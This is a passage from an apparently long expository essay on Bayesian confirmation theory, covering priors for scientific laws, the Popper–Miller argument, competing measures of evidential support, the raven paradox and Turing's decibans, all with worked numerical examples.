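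Haldane's calculation also assumes that the instances are like random draws. Wagenmakers and colleagues apply it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2014, computers had checked this for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and Wagenmakers and colleagues conclude that the conjecture is very unlikely to be false. But someone who had given Pólya's conjecture a prior of 1/2 and checked the numbers in order would have reached odds of about 906 million to 1 in its favour just before the first counterexample. The numbers tested were the smallest ones, which are not a random sample of all numbers.

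#### Hintikka and Solomonoff

In the 1960s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave laws positive priors without choosing each prior separately. With the two properties "raven" and "black", there are four kinds of thing: black ravens, non-black ravens, other black things, and everything else. Hintikka first assigned probabilities to claims about which of these kinds exist. If at least one thing exists, there are 15 possible combinations, and 7 of them contain no non-black ravens. In the simplest version of his system all 15 are equally probable, so "all ravens are black" has a prior of 7/15, even in an infinite universe. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, stays closer to Carnap and adds a rule for correcting the inductive method as evidence comes in. This approach also gives laws a positive probability in infinite domains.

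The figure of 7/15 depends on the vocabulary. If we start with "raven" and "blite" instead, "all ravens are blite" gets 7/15. A version of "blite" in which the unexamined ravens are purple would give a third law the same probability. If some ravens remain unexamined in 2061, at most one of these three laws can be true, so they cannot all have a probability of 7/15. We therefore have to choose which properties count as basic.

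In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious prior, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves that hypothesis's prior probability. Rathmanner and Hutter favour this approach because it removes the need to choose which laws deserve a positive prior. If we allow "all ravens are black", we should presumably also allow "half of ravens are black", and perhaps even "a fraction 1/π of ravens are black". Solomonoff's prior gives all three a positive probability, and gives more to those that are easier to describe.

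How long a program has to be depends on the programming language, so a language with basic words for "blite" and "whack" would favour the blite law. The usual defence is that a program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose language into another, so changing the language changes every length by no more than a fixed amount. But if the translator is 100 bits long, a prior can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Enough evidence can overcome even that when two hypotheses predict different observations, but the black and blite laws predict the same observations of ravens before 2061.

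### What justifies a prior of 0.01?

Sometimes the prior comes from known facts. Haldane's example was the primrose *Primula sinensis*, which has 12 pairs of chromosomes of about equal size. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes 11 times out of 12, and when they do, on average exactly half of the offspring show a new combination of the parents' traits. The hypothesis that the proportion is exactly 1/2 therefore has a prior of 11/12. Haldane calculated that if 160 of 400 seedlings showed a new combination, the probability of this hypothesis would fall to 0.028. Norton would approve, since facts about primroses supply the prior. But nobody can count what proportion of universes obey a given law of physics, so a prior of 0.01 for such a law needs some other defence.

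Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that the prior probability of any universal law should be zero. One of his arguments relies on the principle of indifference, by which alternatives we know nothing about should be equally probable. Consider "all ravens are black" and, for each future year, the law that ravens first examined after that year are white. There are infinitely many of these laws, so if they all had the same positive probability, however small, the total would exceed 1. Each must therefore have probability zero.

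Howson replies that the principle of indifference contradicts itself. Suppose all we know about a glass of wine and water is that it contains at least as much water as wine and at most twice as much. The ratio of water to wine is then between 1 and 2, and by indifference it has a 1/2 chance of being above 3/2. But we could equally well apply the principle to the ratio of wine to water, which is between 1/2 and 1. That ratio has a 1/2 chance of being below 3/4, so the ratio of water to wine has a 1/2 chance of being above 4/3. Both results can be true only if there is no chance that the ratio of water to wine is between 4/3 and 3/2, and indifference gives no reason to think that.

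Popper's other argument, which Langtry sets out, assumes that ravens are independent of one another and that each has the same probability p of being black. The probability that the first n are all black is then pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows unless p is 1. Popper defended independence by saying that letting one raven's colour affect the probability of another's would add a principle of induction to what was supposed to be pure logic. Howson answers that independence is just as substantial an assumption. Someone who accepted it would have the same expectations about the next raven after a million black ones as after none, and logic does not require that either.

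The rules of probability don't require laws to have a prior of zero. Howson cites a 1948 theorem by Alfred Horn and Alfred Tarski, which implies that a single assignment of probabilities can give a positive value to every consistent general claim in a language with a countable vocabulary. But he also shows that no prior can give every possible hypothesis a positive probability. At most 100 mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a probability of 1/100 or more, and at most 1,000 can have 1/1,000 or more. A similar limit holds for every smaller fraction, so we could list all the hypotheses with positive probability one after another. There are too many possible infinite sequences of black and white ravens for any such list, so every prior gives nearly all of them a probability of zero.

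Howson concludes that a prior of zero and a prior of 0.01 are both assumptions, not truths of logic. Hume was right that every inductive argument needs such an assumption, so the probability of 0.91 depends on the prior of 0.01 as well as on the 1,000 ravens. We still have a practical reason to prefer 0.01 to zero for any law we take seriously, because no evidence could correct a prior of zero if the law were true, whereas a single white raven would correct a prior of 0.01 if the law were false. This reason does not settle whether the prior should be 0.01 or 0.0001, and after 1,000 ravens the law is probable with the first prior and improbable with the second.

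Evidence cannot change the relative probability of two laws that both entail it, such as the black and blite laws. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (Masrani 2019) restates a further argument that Popper based on this fact in 1985. White Austrian swans raise the probability of "all swans are white" and "all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white" by the same factor, and the paper infers that probability theory cannot discover general laws. This does not follow, because evidence that fails to favour one law over another can still make both more probable. A thousand black ravens cannot favour the black law over the blite law, but they can raise the probability of "all ravens are black" from 0.01 to about 0.91, because they count heavily against the many hypotheses on which some of those ravens would probably have been another colour.

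### The Popper–Miller argument

In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (1983) argued that even when a law has a positive prior probability and evidence raises it, none of the increase is inductive.

The argument begins by splitting a hypothesis H into two claims, "H or E" and "H or not-E", where E is the evidence. If both claims are true, H must be true, because E and not-E can't both be true. If H is true, both claims are true. H is therefore logically equivalent to the two claims together. "H or E" follows from E. Popper and Miller said that "H or not-E" contains everything in H that goes beyond the evidence.

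They then showed that E always lowers the probability of "H or not-E", apart from extreme cases in which it stays the same. This claim is false only when E is true and H is false, so before the evidence

P(H or not-E) = 1 − P(not-H|E)P(E)

Once we know E, the claim can be true only if H is, so

P(H or not-E | E) = P(H|E) = 1 − P(not-H|E)

Subtracting the earlier probability from the later one gives a change of

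−P(not-H|E) + P(not-H|E)P(E) = −P(not-H|E)P(not-E)

This is negative unless E was already certain or makes H certain.

For example, let H be the law that all the ravens on an island are black, and let E be the claim that the first ten examined are black. H entails E, so "H or E" is true exactly when E is. If P(H) is 0.2 and P(E) is 0.5, then P(H|E) is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

| Claim | Before E | After E | Change |
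|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| H or E | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| H or not-E | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The changes in the probabilities of the two parts always add up to the change in the probability of H, here +0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Popper and Miller concluded that the evidence supports only the part of H that it entails, and counts against the rest. The law becomes more probable because the gain in "H or E" is larger than the loss in "H or not-E".

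### Does "H or not-E" go beyond the evidence?

The calculation is correct, so the dispute is about what the two parts mean. "H or not-E" is equivalent to "if the first ten ravens are black, then all ravens are", where the conditional counts as true if any of the ten is not black. Before the evidence, most of its probability of 0.7 came from the 0.5 chance that at least one of the ten would not be black. Finding that all ten are black rules out that possibility, which is why the probability falls to 0.4. The fall is no reason to doubt that the other ravens are black.

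The claim F, that all the *other* ravens on the island are black, is a more natural candidate for what goes beyond the evidence. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that F is true but at least one of the first ten ravens is not black. Adding this to the 0.2 prior of H gives F a prior of 0.25. After E, the probability of F is 0.4, the same as that of H. The evidence has therefore raised the probability of a claim about unobserved ravens.

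Popper and Miller's split leaves out F because F follows from neither part alone. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* makes the same point about Pythagoras's theorem, which needs the parallel postulate as well as Euclid's other axioms. Most of what a theory implies comes from combining its parts. Richard Jeffrey had already contested in 1984 Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence, and later critics used examples about ravens and real scientific theories.

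Popper and Miller admitted in 1987 that the facts in such examples were correct, but answered that F is still deductively linked to E, because both entail "E or F". "H or not-E" has no such link, since its only consequences in common with E are logical truths. But any claim with that property must be true whenever E is false. Learning E rules out only cases in which the claim was true, so it cannot make the claim more probable. If "going beyond the evidence" requires sharing no consequences with it except logical truths, inductive support is impossible by definition, and a prediction about unseen ravens does not count as going beyond the evidence.

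#### Is the support for "H or E" purely deductive?

Donald Gillies defended the argument in 1986 without relying on that account of "H or not-E". He reasoned that since E entails "H or E", its support for "H or E" must be purely deductive. Any inductive support would then have to be for "H or not-E", but E's support for "H or not-E" is never positive.

Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, replied with two numerical cases in which H and E have the same logical relations. In both, the probability of "H or not-E" falls from 0.8 to 0.6. In one case "H or E" rises from 0.7 to 1, so H gains 0.1 overall. In the other it rises from 0.9 to 1, so H loses 0.1. Logic explains why "H or E" ends at 1 in both cases, but the size of the rise depends on its prior probability, so Eells argued that the amount of support cannot be purely deductive.

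*Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989), by Townsend, also criticises the idea of a deductive part. If Gillies were right, the ten black ravens would give deductive support to almost any hypothesis, including one that they refute, because "H or E" follows from E whatever H is. I. J. Good also found this suspicious. Evidence can support part of a theory that it refutes, since a false theory can have true consequences, but it is absurd to treat that as support for the theory itself.

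#### Equivalent claims and transitivity

Isaac Levi tried to improve the argument. Once we know E, H is true exactly when "H or not-E" is true, so Levi held that E should give both claims the same inductive support. In the island example, E raises the probability of H by 0.2 and lowers that of "H or not-E" by 0.3, so by Levi's standard the change in probability cannot measure inductive support. His principle is correct for firmness, since both claims end up with a probability of 0.4. It is much less plausible for relevance, which also depends on the priors, here 0.2 and 0.7.

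Michael Redhead pointed out in 1985 that the argument involves an already familiar feature of relevance. E supports H but counts against "H or not-E", which H entails, just as in Carnap's chess tournament. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that the theorem is nothing more than this. If the support for H is the sum of the support for its deductive and inductive parts, and the deductive part always gets more support than H, then the inductive part must get negative support. This follows by simple arithmetic for any measure of support, probabilistic or not.

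J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman reversed the argument by splitting H into the cases "H and E" and "H and not-E". The evidence refutes "H and not-E", so all the positive support goes to "H and E", and they concluded that positive support is never purely deductive. *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's "Disproof" of Probabilistic Induction* rejects this reply because these cases are not parts of H in the relevant sense. A part of a theory is something that follows from it, and "H and not-E" does not follow from H. The paper describes Redhead's criticism as stronger.

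#### An alternative without priors

In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) think the difficulties with priors and the Popper–Miller result justify looking for an alternative to probability. Their method needs no prior. It gives each specific hypothesis a "possibility" between 0 and 1, which is the probability of getting a result that fits the hypothesis no better than the observed one does, if the hypothesis is true. A general claim has positive support only if every specific hypothesis that contradicts it has a possibility below 1.

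This avoids having to justify a prior of 0.01, but it is little help in judging whether a law is probable. Suppose that 1,000 ravens picked at random from the population of a million are all black. The law that all million are black has a possibility of 1. So does the hypothesis that exactly one is white, because a sample of 1,000 would miss that bird 99.9% of the time and no other result would fit the hypothesis better. On this method, the sample therefore gives the law no positive support.

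## How degrees of support are measured

Suppose a doctor receives two test results. Result A raises the probability that one patient has an infection from 0.10 to 0.50. Result B raises the probability that another patient has a fractured rib from 0.80 to 0.98. Each result supports a diagnosis in the relevance sense, because it makes the diagnosis more probable, but it isn't obvious which gives more support. A adds 40 percentage points and B only 18, but B leaves the doctor almost certain of the diagnosis, while A leaves the doctor undecided.

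Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, list eight measures of support from the literature, and describe four pieces of evidence that all eight rank in different orders. They then propose a ninth. Most of the debate concerns four measures:

- The **difference** is P(H|E) − P(H).
- The **ratio** is P(H|E) / P(H).
- The **likelihood ratio** is P(E|H) / P(E|not-H), which equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.
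- The **relative distance** is the share of the possible rise or fall that the evidence achieves. If E raises the probability of H, it is [P(H|E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)]. If E lowers it, it is [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(H), which is negative.

Result A raises the odds of infection from 1:9 to 1:1, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Result B raises the odds of a fracture from 4:1 to 49:1, so its likelihood ratio is 12.25.

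| | A (0.10 to 0.50) | B (0.80 to 0.98) | Stronger support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.18 | A |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.2 | A |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 12.25 | B |
| Relative distance | 0.44 | 0.90 | B |

The four measures produce different rankings as well as different scores, so no change of units could reconcile them. On all four, however, E supports H exactly when E raises the probability of H. They also give the same ranking when two pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis with the same prior, because each gives the higher score to the evidence that leaves the hypothesis more probable.

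Some other measures fail even this last condition. The measure Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, P(E|H) − P(E|not-H), can give a lower score to evidence that raises the probability of H more. Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.5. Evidence with a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false scores 0.6 and raises the probability of H to 0.75. Evidence with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 scores only 0.09 but raises the probability of H to 0.91.

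### The condition behind each measure

In *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2013) assume that support depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis H, the evidence E and both together. They also assume that, of two pieces of evidence, the one that leaves a given hypothesis more probable supports it more. They prove that adding a third condition rules out every measure except the ratio and those that always give the same order as the ratio. Adding a different third condition instead does the same for the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out similar theorems for the difference and the relative distance.

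The condition for the difference is that, when two hypotheses are incompatible, evidence supports "one or the other" more than it supports the first exactly when it makes the second more probable. Suppose a single culprit committed a murder, and a clue raises the probability that it was the butler from 0.1 to 0.5 and the probability that it was the cook from 0.2 to 0.3. The probability that it was one or the other then rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Since the clue makes the cook more probable, the condition requires "the butler or the cook" to gain more support than "the butler". It does by the difference (0.5 against 0.4) but not by the ratio (2.7 against 5). *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (Eells and Fitelson, 2000) calls the difference the most standard measure, and Franz Huber has argued for it.

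The ratio follows from the version of the law of likelihood that says E supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when E is more probable given the first. By Bayes' theorem the ratio equals P(E|H) / P(E), and P(E) is the same for both hypotheses. Peter Milne argued in 1996 that the logarithm of the ratio was the one true measure of support. Most philosophers who have compared the measures now reject the ratio measure, partly because the ratio can never exceed 1/P(H). The fracture had an initial probability of 0.8, so even an X-ray that proved it would score only 1.25, while result A scored 5 for raising the probability of an infection to 0.5.

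The condition that favors the likelihood ratio is that an independent piece of evidence should count equally whether it comes first or second. For the patient who tested positive twice, the first result raised the probability of disease from 0.1% to 9% and the second raised it from 9% to 91%. If the tests err independently, the two results seem equally good evidence. But the second result is about nine times as strong as the first by the difference measure and about a ninth as strong by the ratio measure. The likelihood ratio is 99 both times. According to I. J. Good, Alan Turing used this measure in wartime codebreaking, where evidence also arrived piece by piece. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, defends the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the only good candidate for a scale with equal intervals.

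Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori derive the relative distance from an analogy with logic. A jack must be a face card, but a face card need not be a jack, so entailment isn't symmetric. Refutation is, since an ace can't be a face card and a face card can't be an ace. Crupi and Tentori require partial support and partial refutation to follow the same pattern. If E counts against H, then H must count against E to the same degree. If E supports H, then not-H must support not-E to the same degree, just as "jack entails face card" is equivalent to "not a face card entails not a jack". Of the measures that meet the two starting assumptions, only the relative distance and its rescalings meet both requirements.

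Crupi and colleagues also derived the relative distance in another way. They took seven of the eight older measures and divided each score by the highest or lowest score that the hypothesis could have received, which turned all seven measures into the relative distance.

The analogy is less compelling when evidence is fallible. Suppose one machine reports whether a card is an ace and another reports whether it is a face card, and each is right 95% of the time. A report of an ace from the first machine and a report of a face card from the second count against each other, and Crupi and colleagues see no reason why they should do so to different degrees. If the machines err independently, the relative distance is −0.47 in both directions, while the likelihood ratio is 0.46 in one and 0.50 in the other. Few people would have a firm opinion about such a small difference. Glass and McCartney (2015),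 in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, reply that the likelihood ratio respects the analogy in cases of outright proof and refutation, and that this is arguably enough.

### Aircraft and gliders

Glass and McCartney base their argument on an example that George Schlesinger published in 1995. Engineers find a flaw in a type of aircraft, which raises the probability of a crash on a given flight from one in a billion to one in 100. In the other case, a soldier landing by glider behind enemy lines has a 26% chance of dying, which bad weather raises to 27%. Schlesinger thought that the flaw was obviously much stronger evidence of a crash than the weather was of a death.

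| | Aircraft | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | just under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 10 million | 1.04 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 10 million | 1.05 |
| Relative distance | just under 0.01 | 0.0135 |

The difference and the relative distance both put the glider slightly ahead, which Glass and McCartney consider a reason to reject them. They also reject the ratio, which leaves only the likelihood ratio. The ratio treats two hypotheses as equally supported whenever they give the evidence the same probability. Glass and McCartney's principle is that the evidence should support the first of two such hypotheses more strongly if it would be less probable with the first false than with the second false.

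Schlesinger's example is persuasive about very small probabilities, but it does not show that the proportional increase always determines the strength of support. If that were so, nothing could strongly support a hypothesis that was already probable. Glass and McCartney also warn against extending the example too far.

### Arguments that depend on the measure

In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* (1999), Fitelson showed that many well-known arguments about evidence are valid on some measures of support and invalid on others. The people who made these arguments often didn't say which measure they were using.

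One such argument concerns the blite ravens. Suppose "all ravens are black" has a prior of 0.01, "all ravens are blite" has a prior a million times smaller, and observing some black ravens doubles both probabilities. The ratio is 2 for each law, so by that measure the birds support both equally. The difference is 0.01 for the black law and 0.00000001 for the blite law, and the relative distances are nearly the same as these. The likelihood ratios are 2.02 and 2.00. By three of the four measures, then, the birds support the black law more strongly, though only slightly by the likelihood ratio. Bayesians who have noticed this result do not regard it as a solution to Goodman's problem, because the whole advantage comes from the priors.

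The Popper–Miller argument also depends on the measure, because it requires the support for the two parts of a law to add up to the support for the law. This is true of differences but not of ratios. In the island example, the ratios for the two parts are 2 and 0.57. Their sum is 2.57 and their product is 1.14, but the ratio for the law is 2.

*The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (Brössel, 2013) considers more measures than Fitelson did and finds that none of them makes every important argument valid. If one did, that would be a reason to adopt it.

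### An experiment with urns

Crupi and colleagues also compared the measures with people's judgements, using data that Tentori and others had collected from 26 participants. The experimenters had two urns, A with 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and B with 15 black and 25 white. For each participant they secretly chose an urn at random, then drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw the participant judged how strongly the result counted for or against each urn having been chosen.

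The task can separate the measures because, over a run of black balls, the difference in probability shrinks while the likelihood ratio grows. The first black ball raises the probability of urn A from 0.5 to 0.67, a difference of 0.17 and a likelihood ratio of 2. After five black balls, the probability is 0.979. A sixth raises it to 0.992, a difference of 0.012, but the likelihood ratio is now 2.5 because black balls are running out faster in urn B.

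For each participant and each measure, the researchers calculated the correlation between the ten scores and the ten judgements. The averages over all 26 participants were:

| | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Ratio | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| Difference | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The posterior probability did worst, so these participants could apparently distinguish how much a draw supported a hypothesis from how probable the hypothesis was. Doctors often fail to make this distinction with test results. The top two measures were close. The relative distance did better than the likelihood ratio for 18 of the 26 participants, but its lead on urn A was not statistically significant. Nozick's measure was just behind them, at 0.730 and 0.745, although it violates a condition that almost everyone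 in the debate accepts.

The correlations also depend on the formula the researchers chose for each measure. For the likelihood ratio, they used a version that runs from −1 to 1. For the ratio measure, they used the ratio minus 1 instead of its logarithm. Rewriting a measure in this way leaves its rankings unchanged but can change its correlation with people's judgements. Even if one measure had clearly matched those judgements best, this would have shown only how people judge support when drawing balls from urns, and their judgements could be poor.

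### Black ravens and green apples

"All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". If laws gain support from their instances, and equivalent statements gain the same support, then a green apple supports "all ravens are black". These two assumptions produce the raven paradox even without Hempel's definition.

Hempel accepted the conclusion and explained that it seems absurd because we usually know in advance that the object is an apple, and we learn nothing about ravens from the colour of something we know is not a raven. Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, point out that Hempel's own theory rules this explanation out. On his definition, evidence that confirms a law without background knowledge still confirms it whatever background knowledge we add. Probability theory has no such restriction,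 so an observation can raise the probability of a law on its own yet leave it unchanged given something we already know.

Quine rejected the conclusion because he thought that only instances of natural kinds support laws, and that "non-black" and "non-raven" are not natural kinds. Most Bayesians instead accept that the apple may support the law, but try to show that it provides much less support than a black raven does.

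Suppose there are 20 million ravens and a trillion non-black objects (the second figure is a guess, and probably too low), and that the only alternative to the law that all ravens are black is that 1% of them, or 200,000 birds, are not. A raven picked at random is certain to be black if the law is true and has a 99% chance of being black if the law is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A non-black object picked at random is certain not to be a raven if the law is true and has a 99.99998% chance of not being one if the law is false, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.0000002.

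About 50,000 non-black objects like the apple would together support the law as much as one black raven does. That figure is roughly the number of non-black objects divided by the number of ravens, and it barely changes if we assume a different small number of exceptions. On all four measures, the raven supports the law more than the apple does, because both observations concern the same hypothesis with the same prior. If the prior is 1/2, the raven adds 0.0025 to the probability of the law and the apple adds 0.00000005.

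These calculations assume that we know whether someone picked from the ravens or from the non-black objects. If they picked from all objects and got a black raven or a green apple, we also need assumptions about how many things of each kind there would be if the law were false. Suppose the numbers of ravens and of non-black objects would be the same whether or not the law is true. The apple then supports the law very slightly, because a world without the 200,000 non-black ravens must have 200,000 more non-black objects of other kinds. It is more natural to assume that the proportions of ravens and of black non-ravens among all objects would be the same. Then the proportion of non-black non-ravens, such as green apples, is also the same, so the apple gives no support, while the black raven still has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this observation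 to Mat Coakley.

If the number of ravens depends on whether the law that all ravens are black is true, a black raven can count against the law. In an example Good gave in 1967, we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 ravens, all of them black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random from all the birds, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, so the observation divides the odds on the law by about ten. If they had picked from the ravens alone, a black one would have slightly favoured the law.

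Hempel objected that Good had relied on factual knowledge about the two worlds, whereas Hempel's question was what a black raven shows someone who knows nothing else. Good answered with an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who thinks it very unlikely that there are any ravens. The baby is therefore nearly certain that all ravens are black, since a law about ravens is trivially true if there are none. Seeing a black raven shows the baby that ravens exist, and since they might come in several colours, the law becomes less probable. Fitelson and Hawthorne find this example completely unconvincing, because nobody has a clear account of which probabilities a mind with no factual knowledge should have. We know enough about actual ravens to reject Good's assumption, since it would be strange if a law about their colour were true only when they are scarce. We can be less sure that the ravens we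 see are picked at random, since a birdwatcher who sees all their ravens in one valley may be looking at a few related families.

### Joining an irrelevant claim to a theory

If a theory entails an observation, then so does the theory combined with any other claim. On the simplest hypothetico-deductive view, the bending of starlight therefore confirms both general relativity and the combination "general relativity is true and Napoleon disliked cheese". Theo Kuipers thinks this is acceptable, because the observation does not confirm the separate claim that Napoleon disliked cheese. Bayesians can also say how much support the combination gets.

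In the island example, observing ten black ravens raised the probability of the law from 0.2 to 0.4. The claim that a coin in a Paris drawer lies heads up has a probability of 1/2 both before and after the observations. The probability that the law and the coin claim are both true rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

| | Law alone | Law and coin |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.67 | 2.25 |
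| Relative distance | 0.25 | 0.11 |

On every measure except the ratio, the combined claim gets less support than the law. If the added claim had a probability of one in a million, the difference and the relative distance would fall almost to zero. The likelihood ratio would fall only to 2, so on that measure the ravens would still give substantial support to the law combined with an absurd claim. The combination would remain extremely improbable, which makes this result less strange. The solution assumes that the added claim is independent of the law, of the evidence and of the two together, so it would not apply to the claim that somebody had painted the first ten ravens black.

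Crupi and Tentori pointed out in 2010 that two of the measures run into trouble when evidence counts against a theory. Suppose evidence lowers a theory's probability from 0.4 to 0.2. Adding the coin gives a combined claim whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The difference shrinks from −0.2 to −0.1, and the likelihood ratio moves from 0.38 to 0.44, closer to the neutral value of 1. By either measure, a scientist could make the evidence count less against a theory by adding something irrelevant to it. The relative distance is −0.5 with or without the coin.

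### Do we have to choose?

Some philosophers, including Howson, see the number of competing measures as a reason to doubt that a quantitative theory of support is possible. Alan Hájek and James Joyce suggest instead that different measures may capture distinct and complementary kinds of support. Roche, answering Glass and McCartney in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, takes a similar view. He describes four natural ways to make "increase in probability" precise, and argues that all of them have a place in the theory but that the likelihood ratio is not an adequate measure of any of them. A defender of the likelihood ratio could accept this and say that the ratio instead measures how well the evidence distinguishes the hypothesis from its negation.

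Under pluralism, anyone who argues that E supports one theory more than another still has to say in what sense, and then keep to it. Pluralism also explains why the doctor's two results were hard to compare. If a treatment helps only when the diagnosis is right, its expected benefit rises in proportion to the difference between the diagnosis's new and old probabilities, so result A strengthens the case for such a treatment more than B does. By the ratio measure, the infection became 5 times as probable and the fracture about 1.2 times. A laboratory that knows how reliable its test is, but knows nothing about the patient, can report only the likelihood ratio, and by that measure B was the stronger result. The relative distance measures how much of the remaining doubt each result removed, which was 44% for A and 90% for B.

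## Whether the numbers form a usable scale

A scale for evidence needs a zero, a constant unit, a rule for adding, and agreement between users. A kitchen scale has all four. It reads zero when it is empty, and a gram is the same amount throughout its range. The weights of two bags add up to the weight of both together, and two cooks who weigh the same bag get the same figure.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio provides the first three. Evidence that leaves the odds unchanged has a ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Supporting evidence scores above zero and opposing evidence below it. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the odds form of Bayes' theorem becomes

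posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log-likelihood ratio

Differences in probability also add up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 followed by one from 0.4 to 0.5 makes a total rise of 0.3. But a percentage point is a poor unit of support. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good compares a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 with one from 0.75 to 1. Both are 25 points, but the second requires proof. A rise of 25 points from 0.9 is impossible.

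### Decibans

Good worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Turing called a likelihood ratio of 10 a "ban", after the town of Banbury, where a printer made the sheets they wrote on. A tenth of a ban is a deciban:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀[P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] decibans

A ratio of 10 is therefore 10 decibans, a ratio of 100 is 20, a ratio of 2 is about 3, and a ratio of 1/10 is −10. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. Good thought a deciban was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that people can perceive.

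One person in a thousand has the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, or about −30 decibans. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99, which adds about 20 decibans and brings the total to about −10, or odds of about 1 to 10. If the tests err independently, a second positive result brings the total to about +10, or odds of about 10 to 1.

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, so each six adds 3 decibans of support for loading. Any other result is 4/5 as probable if the die is loaded, so it subtracts about 1. If the die is fair, each throw subtracts 0.3 decibans on average, so it takes about 33 throws to collect 10 decibans in favour of fairness.

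### Putting the numbers into words

Harold Jeffreys attached verbal grades to Bayes factors, the ratios of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the same data. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, merged two of his grades and then proposed their own:

| Jeffreys | Grade | Kass and Raftery | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
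| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 100 | Decisive | Over 150 | Very strong |

A Bayes factor of 15 is "strong" in one scheme and only "positive" in the other. Kass and Raftery describe such grades as rough statements about scientific standards of evidence, not as a calibration of the numbers. The word "decisive" can also mislead, because it suggests the evidence settles the matter. The positive test for the rare disease has a ratio of 99, just short of "decisive", yet the patient is still probably healthy.

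Forensic scientists face this problem whenever they report a match to a court. *The Bayes’ factor* (Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues, 2021) argues that they should report the Bayes factor, which they usually call the likelihood ratio, instead of using vague phrases such as "consistent with". The expert says how much more probable the findings are on the prosecution's account than on the defence's, and the judge or jury combines this with the other evidence.

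One of their examples concerns a crime in a town with 10,000 men of suitable age. The criminal left mineral traces that could only have come from the local mine, where 200 of the men work underground. The police find similar traces on a suspect's clothes. Assuming all the miners have such traces, the probability of finding them on the suspect is 1 if he is guilty and 199/9,999, or about 0.02, if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is about 50, or 17 decibans, which counts as strong under both schemes. But if there is no other evidence against him, the prior odds on his guilt are 1 to 9,999, or −40 decibans. The total is −23 decibans, which means he is 99.5% likely to be innocent. Kass and Raftery cite a proposal that forensic evidence alone should be conclusive only if it brings the odds on guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. In this town, that would take a likelihood ratio of about 10 million.

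### The probability of the evidence if a theory is false

The calculation for the mine works because the court has a list of everyone who might be guilty. A laboratory can similarly estimate how often healthy people test positive by testing people it knows to be healthy. For a general theory, the alternative is the catch-all hypothesis that the theory is false. If R₁, R₂ and so on are all the possible rivals, then

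P(E|not-H) = P(R₁|not-H) × P(E|R₁) + P(R₂|not-H) × P(E|R₂) + …

Nobody can write out this sum for general relativity, because some of its rivals may be theories that nobody has thought of.

Suppose, using invented figures, that general relativity gave the 1919 eclipse result a probability of 0.9 and Newton's theory gave it 0.01. If general relativity is false, there is a 90% chance that Newton was right and a 10% chance that the truth is some unknown theory. If the unknown theories rule out the observed bending of starlight, the probability of the result given that general relativity is false, P(E|not-H), is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which is 20 decibans. If they predict the bending as well as general relativity does, P(E|not-H) is 0.099 and the ratio is about 9, or roughly 10 decibans. Two physicists could therefore agree about everything Einstein's and Newton's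 theories predicted and still disagree about whether the evidence provided 10 decibans of support or 20. The 10% is also a guess, and a larger share for the unknown theories would widen the gap.

#### When weights do not add

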